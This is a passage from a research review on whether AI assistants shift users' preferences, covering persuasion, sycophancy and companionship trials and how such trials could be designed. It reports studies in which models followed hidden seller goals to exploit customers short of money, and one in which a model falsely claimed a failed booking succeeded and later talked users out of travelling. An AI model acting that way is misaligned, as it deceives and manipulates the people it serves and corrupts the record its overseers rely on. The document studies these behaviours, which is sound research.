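Language models simulated the users in both experiments, so neither shows that deployed assistants target people. Developers also have reasons to avoid training directly on users' ratings. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes chat models in commercial use, reports that people tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and pleasantries are common. The developers found that models predicting these ratings were unsuitable for direct training, and used them only as additional scores for ranking candidate answers.

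Researchers can look for targeting by sending pairs of messages that differ in a single sentence. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* with 15 models acting as customer service assistants. They first recorded which of two options each model recommended, then secretly instructed it to promote the other. Fourteen models followed the instruction. For example, one recommended a $420 refund over a $150 voucher in all 20 trials, but when told to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and cited the customer's shortage of money as a reason.

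The researchers measured targeting by taking the rise in exploitative answers that the seller's secret goal caused when a customer said money was tight, then subtracting the rise it caused when the customer said money was no issue. Across the nine open-source models, the difference was 10.4 percentage points. It was 6.7 points for anxious customers compared with calm ones. Customers who said they knew little about the subject were exploited slightly less than those who said they understood it. The baseline here is the same model without the seller's goal. Turning memory off would not have revealed the effect, because the goal would have remained in the instructions.

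### Agents that buy and book for the user

Personal agents can make purchases and bookings as well as give advice, which makes choices weaker evidence of users' preferences. Someone who picks a hotel from a list reveals something about what they value, but an agent's pick may reflect the user's wishes, the model's tendencies or a seller's instructions, and the user may never have seen the alternatives.

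*Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents learn how their users want to be helped, for example when to ask for confirmation before acting. Each agent worked with four simulated users over 99 sessions that represented four months. Agents that retrieved notes from memory did no better than agents without memory at selecting the user's preferred way of working. Agents tended to fall back on the underlying model's default behaviour. The study did not cover tastes in products, but an agent that fell back on similar defaults when shopping would make its users' tastes look more alike than they are.

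An agent could also distort the record by talking people out of things. In another setting of the Williams study, a booking tool failed, and users gave poor ratings when the assistant admitted it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers filtered out conversations that a second model judged harmful, it instead learned to discourage users from travelling. In a log of bookings, those users would appear to have lost interest in the trip.

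*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a system shapes users' wishes to suit its own ends while seeming to serve those wishes. An agent's purchases can't show whether this has happened. Researchers would have to switch the agent off and ask users to choose from the same test menu.

### Combining baselines

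A trial with several baselines can divide up a shift that a single comparison would lump together. To extend the invented example, suppose confidence rises by these amounts:

| Condition | Rise in confidence | Added by this step |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0 | – |
| Fixed text with the same facts | 2 | 2 (information) |
| Model before feedback training, memory off | 3 | 1 (conversation) |
| Finished model, memory off | 5 | 2 (feedback training) |
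| Finished model, memory on | 6 | 1 (memory) |

The division depends on how closely the conditions match in other respects, and detecting a 1-point step takes about 36 times as many people per group as detecting the full 6 points.

The steps may also interact. Suppose the researchers add a group that uses the earlier model with memory on, and the group's confidence rises by 3 points, the same as with memory off. Memory would then have no effect before feedback training but add 1 point afterwards. This would suggest that training had taught the model to use its memory to please people. The five conditions in the table could not show this.

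Developers could also disable memory for a random group of users to measure its effect in ordinary use, over months and on a large scale. To avoid carry-over, they should assign users to groups when they first join. Some users without memory would retype their details in each conversation, which would make the groups more alike. Even a perfect experiment would measure only the 1 point that memory adds.

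Comparing a model's answers across training stages takes much less work, because researchers can put the same questions to every saved version. But they need to choose the questions carefully. The models Zhang and colleagues trained scored about the same as the original on standard sycophancy tests, and the change appeared only when the researchers separated users who were at fault from those who were not.

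A developer that compares each release only with the previous one is using a stepwise baseline, which can miss a shift that builds up gradually. To measure the total shift, the developer would have to keep the version from before feedback training and test every new release against it.

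## Trials with people who talk to assistants

Randomised trials can replace some of the invented numbers in the confidence example with real ones. The largest are persuasion trials, in which researchers tell a language model to argue for a position and measure how far people's views move. These trials measure attitudes, and ordinary assistants are usually not told to persuade anyone. However, a few of the trials compare personalised conversations directly with generic ones. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that explicitly personalised the model's messages. Most of the studies it reviewed used one-off scenarios, such as rating a single message.

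### Personalised and generic persuasion

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 900 people debated topics such as school uniforms for about ten minutes with either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents had access to the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 just before and just after the debate.

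GPT-4 with personal data raised the odds of greater agreement with the opponent by 81.2%, compared with a human opponent who had no such data. That figure combines the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4 and the effect of giving GPT-4 the data. GPT-4 without the data raised the odds by 21.9%, which was not statistically significant. The data alone therefore raised the odds by about 49% (1.812 divided by 1.219).

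The original article reported this difference as significant (P = 0.04) because of a calculation error. In *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) give an increase of 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6% (P = 0.07). They now say this comparison can't conclusively establish any advantage from personalisation.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three much larger experiments, with 76,977 UK adults and 19 language models. A model argued for one side of a political issue in conversations averaging nine minutes, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100. The researchers personalised the conversations by giving the model the participant's initial rating and reasons, training it on conversations that included such data, or using a reward model to pick the reply most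 likely to persuade that person.

In the journal version by Hackenburg and colleagues, a generic conversation moved people by 8.5 points compared with no persuasive conversation. Personalisation added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), or about 5%. It added no more than 1 point in any experiment.

These results conflict less than they seem to. If 30% of people end up agreeing with a generic GPT-4 opponent, raising the odds of agreement by 48.7% would bring that share to 39%, with a corrected confidence interval of 29% to 49%. Salvi and colleagues' trial is therefore compatible with a large benefit from personalisation, a small one like Hackenburg and colleagues', or none.

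Differences in design may explain the rest. In the debates, GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each stage, which left little room to present evidence or learn about its opponent. Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations had up to ten turns, so even the generic model could adapt to what people told it. Their models also seem to have persuaded people largely with information. Instructing a model to focus on facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, and such arguments may work on most people regardless of age or party. Neither team tested whether these differences account for the gap.

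Salvi and colleagues did not follow up their participants. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some of theirs again after a month and found that 36–42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained. If the part of the effect due to personalisation faded at the same rate, less than 0.2 points of it would be left.

One possible baseline is an assistant that has another participant's profile, but a trial of donation appeals raises a problem with it. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compared personalised messages, generic messages and messages tailored to someone else. Personalised messages raised more money than generic ones in only one of the two studies, while messages tailored to someone else did worst in both. A mismatched profile can evidently put people off, so using one as the baseline would exaggerate the benefit of personalisation.

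### Fixed texts, model versions and human listeners

Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments also give rough figures for the earlier breakdown of an assistant's influence. A fixed 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points, and a conversation with GPT-4o added 2.9. Personalisation added an average of 0.4 across models. An auditor who compared only personalised and generic conversations would detect the 0.4 points but miss the other 9.

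The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version, a difference about eight times the effect of personalisation. The researchers attribute this to changes in OpenAI's training after the initial stage, since they believe the two versions are the same size. The later version also made more inaccurate claims. People now mostly use newer models than any in these trials, and the effects of those models could differ by at least as much.

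When the baseline is a conversation with another person, it can look as if AI has shifted preferences even though most of the change was in the group that talked to a person. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with a chatbot or a stranger, then assigned them to one or the other, largely at random, for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of the 529 people who had talked to the chatbot said they would choose AI next time, compared with 45.5% of the 415 who had talked to a stranger.

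Most of the 25-point gap comes from the stranger group moving towards people, rather than the chatbot group moving towards AI. The published counts show that 68% of the chatbot group and 62% of the stranger group had chosen AI at the start. Measured against these starting preferences, the chatbot group moved only about 2 points towards AI, while the stranger group moved about 17 points towards people. (These figures are approximate because the wording of the question changed slightly.) There was no group without a conversation to show what would have happened anyway.

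The participants may also have corrected their beliefs. After talking to a stranger, they rated human listeners as much less judgmental than they had expected. Someone who learns this may choose a human listener next time without valuing sympathy or privacy any differently.

### Trials lasting several weeks

Three trials followed people for weeks. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) varied how warm and personal a model was. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) varied how readily a model affirmed users' views. Shi and colleagues, working with OpenAI, varied what people talked about with ChatGPT.

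| | Kirk and colleagues | Ibrahim and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks | 12 conversations in three weeks | At least 5 minutes a day for 28 days |
| Main comparison | Relationship-seeking or relationship-avoiding model | Sycophantic or neutral model | Personal or non-personal topics |
| Participants | 1,996 started; 91% finished | 1,364; 84% of those with an AI completed every session | 2,539 enrolled; 981 analysed |
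| Outcome closest to a preference | Intention to seek AI companionship | Inclination to ask the AI, not friends or family, for advice | Choosing AI to discuss personal issues |
| Difference | 5.8 points out of 100 | 0.37 points on a 7-point scale | 12.8 percentage points |
| Last measurement | End of trial | End of trial | End of trial |

#### Wanting and liking

Kirk and colleagues changed the model's behaviour with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to its internal activations. Adding the vector to Llama-3.1-70B made it friendlier and more likely to claim feelings and experiences, while subtracting it made the model cooler and more formal. They randomly assigned each participant one of five vector strengths.

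The researchers measured liking by asking people after every conversation how likeable and engaging the model was. They measured wanting by asking people each week how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over, and by asking at the end of the study how likely they were to seek AI companionship in future.

How much people wanted the models and how much they liked them diverged over time. In the first session, people rated relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4. Meanwhile, people's sadness at the end of the week increased, and it increased faster with relationship-seeking models. The increase came mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose access. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding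 one, one additional person came to want the model more while liking it less.

The 5.8-point difference in people's intentions is among the better evidence that an assistant can shift a preference. Everyone answered the same question about AI companionship in general, and the analysis adjusted for their initial answers. But the comparison is with models steered to be less friendly than usual, so the shift relative to the ordinary model could be smaller. In a separate study, 1,506 people each had only one conversation, and the model's friendliness made no detectable difference to their intentions a month later.

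The trial also included a non-personalised baseline. Half of the participants had a model that remembered earlier conversations. They noticed, rating its memory at 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 in the other half. But memory had no detectable effect on how likeable, engaging or helpful people found the model. It moved their view of the model 3 points from "tool" towards "friend", while relationship-seeking behaviour moved it 14 points. Even without memory, participants rated relationship-seeking models 13 points more personalised than relationship-avoiding ones.

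#### Agreeable assistants and personal conversations

In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, no model had memory of earlier conversations. GPT-4o affirmed users' views in the sycophantic group, challenged them in a second group and stayed neutral in a third. A fourth group had no AI. On average, people still preferred to ask friends and family for advice, but this preference was 0.37 points (0.19 standard deviations) weaker in the sycophantic group than in the neutral one.

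However, each group answered questions about its own assistant, so people with identical tastes could have given different answers because one assistant was more pleasant to talk to. In another of the team's studies, 500 people tried all three styles, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. The gap in the long trial also appeared early and persisted, which suggests that people may have quickly formed an opinion of their assistant and kept it. To test for a change in taste, the researchers would have had to ask all groups about the same assistant.

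A question about satisfaction with real-world social interactions avoided this problem because its subject was the same for everyone. The sycophantic group averaged 5.51 out of 7 and the neutral group 5.70. This small difference may mean that easy affirmation makes human company seem less rewarding, but satisfaction isn't a preference. There was no sign of a change in habits, as the two groups spent similar amounts of time with other people.

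In Shi and colleagues' longer study, everyone answered the same question about AI. The share who would choose AI to discuss personal issues rose from 31.6% to 43.2% among people assigned personal topics and fell from 20.2% to 19.0% among those assigned non-personal ones, a difference of 12.8 percentage points between the two changes (11.6 + 1.2). Among people free to talk about anything, the share rose almost as much as in the personal-topic group, from 24.9% to 34.4%.

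The groups were 11 points apart at the start, which would be very unlikely by chance if they were of similar size. More than 60% of the people who enrolled are missing from the analysis, mostly because they dropped out or missed tasks. The remaining groups may have differed in other ways that adjusting for starting preferences can't fully correct. The study also had no group without AI, so it measures the effect of the topic, not of using ChatGPT.

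### Moral judgements two weeks later

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate how immoral various acts were on a 9-point scale. Each person then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot instructed to change their rating, and four with one that kept to non-moral subjects. Forty-seven of them rated the acts again 14–16 days later.

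Where the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 straight after the conversation and to 6.81 at follow-up. Ratings of the control acts also fell, from 5.58 to 5.55 and then 5.38. Subtracting the control changes gives a shift of −0.47 on both occasions, so the effect lasted but did not grow, although Teng and colleagues report that it grew stronger over the two weeks. Where the chatbot argued for strictness, the shift relative to the control acts increased from 1.25 to 1.52, but this comparison covers only 26 people, and the change between their last two ratings was not significant.

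The chatbot argued for leniency when someone's first rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below 5. Extreme ratings tend to move back towards the middle when people rate again, which would look like successful persuasion. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation, but choosing the direction at random would have been a stronger safeguard. The trial measured a moral attitude, which is closer to a preference than a factual belief is. It can't show whether people behaved differently.

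### Writing assistants with a slant

Assistants can also influence people who are not asking for advice. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Those who wrote with a language model set up to favour one side were twice as likely as those who wrote without AI to produce a paragraph that agreed with the model, according to Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*. They were also more likely to express the same opinion in a survey afterwards.

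Two later experiments with 2,582 people, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, extended this to other issues. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that these included standardised testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* found that people's attitudes moved towards the position the autocomplete suggestions favoured. Neither warning people beforehand nor telling them about the bias afterwards reduced the shift, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*.

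*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests an explanation. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had already determined which ideas they would see. Someone who could think of good arguments on both sides might therefore spend the session considering only one side. The study is not strictly causal, so this remains a hypothesis.

All these experiments measured attitudes soon after the writing task, so they can't show whether the shift lasted. As in the rating experiments, the researchers chose the bias themselves, so the results don't show that commercial assistants have learned one.

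### Usage logs without a baseline

Logs of ordinary use avoid the artificial setting of a trial but usually provide no comparison group. For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Anthropic used automated methods to analyse 1.5 million conversations with its assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. The analysis covered several forms of potential disempowerment, including distortion of the user's view of reality. The paper estimates that about one in 1,300 conversations had severe potential for such distortion, which would be about 76,000 a day if there were 100 million conversations daily. About one in 300 conversations involved a severely vulnerable user.

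The study measured the content of conversations, not users' beliefs or preferences before and after them, so these rates don't show how much Claude changed anyone. People who already hold distorted beliefs may bring them to an assistant, and some might have received worse encouragement from a friend or an online forum.

The logs help in planning trials because they show how rare serious cases are. At the estimated rate, 2,000 people having 20 conversations each would produce only about 30 conversations with severe potential for distortion. A trial of that size could measure a small average shift but would provide little information about the people at greatest risk.

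### A trial that could detect an induced preference shift

An adequate trial would need at least four groups: an assistant with memory, the same assistant without memory, an earlier version without feedback training, and no assistant. Participants should be new to the assistant to limit carry-over from earlier use. Because so many people now use AI, newcomers may be hard to find and may be unusual. A developer could instead randomise which existing users receive a new version first, though this gives only a stepwise baseline.

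The trial should last at least three months. Kirk and colleagues' results were still changing in the fourth week, and a single conversation had no detectable effect on intentions a month later. Researchers should test everyone at the start, each month and at the end. They should then move all participants to the same condition and test them again a month later to see which effects last.

All participants must take the same preference test, and they should take it without an assistant. It could ask people to choose between activities, products and sources of advice, including some that the assistant never mentioned. Separate questions about facts and expectations would help distinguish changed beliefs from changed tastes.

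Some choices in these trials should have real consequences. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) let people choose products with a chatbot's help and then decide whether to keep their choice or take cash. It randomly designated one in five products as sponsored. Even with labels and a briefing about the sponsorship, participants chose a sponsored product 55.5% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance. The chatbot was still promoting products when people chose, so a preference test should offer a similar choice after the assistant has gone.

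The number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 − r²) / d².

Here d is the shift in standard deviations, and r is the correlation between people's scores at the start and the end. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the shift.

Suppose the shift is 0.1 standard deviations and r is 0.6. On a 0–10 scale with a standard deviation of 2, that is a shift of 0.2 points. The formula gives 2 × 7.84 × 0.64 / 0.01, or about 1,000 people per group. If 15% drop out, researchers need to recruit about 1,180 per group, or 4,720 for four groups, and somewhat more to allow for several comparisons.

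Other complications can raise the number much further:

- **Use of other assistants:** if 30% of the group without an assistant use one anyway, and it has the same effect, the measured shift falls to 0.07. Researchers then need about 2,400 people per group.
- **Fading:** if only 40% of the shift remains after a month, as in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, detecting it takes about 7,400 people per group.
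- **Small effects of personalisation:** an effect of 0.43 points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25 is only 0.017 standard deviations. Detecting it takes about 34,000 people per group, even if nobody drops out.

Kirk and colleagues had about 1,000 people in each group of their memory comparison, so on these assumptions they could reliably detect a shift of 0.1 standard deviations but not one of 0.017. Few academic teams could recruit tens of thousands of people for several months. The developer of a popular assistant could run a trial of that size with a tiny fraction of its users, provided those users consented and outside researchers could check the results.
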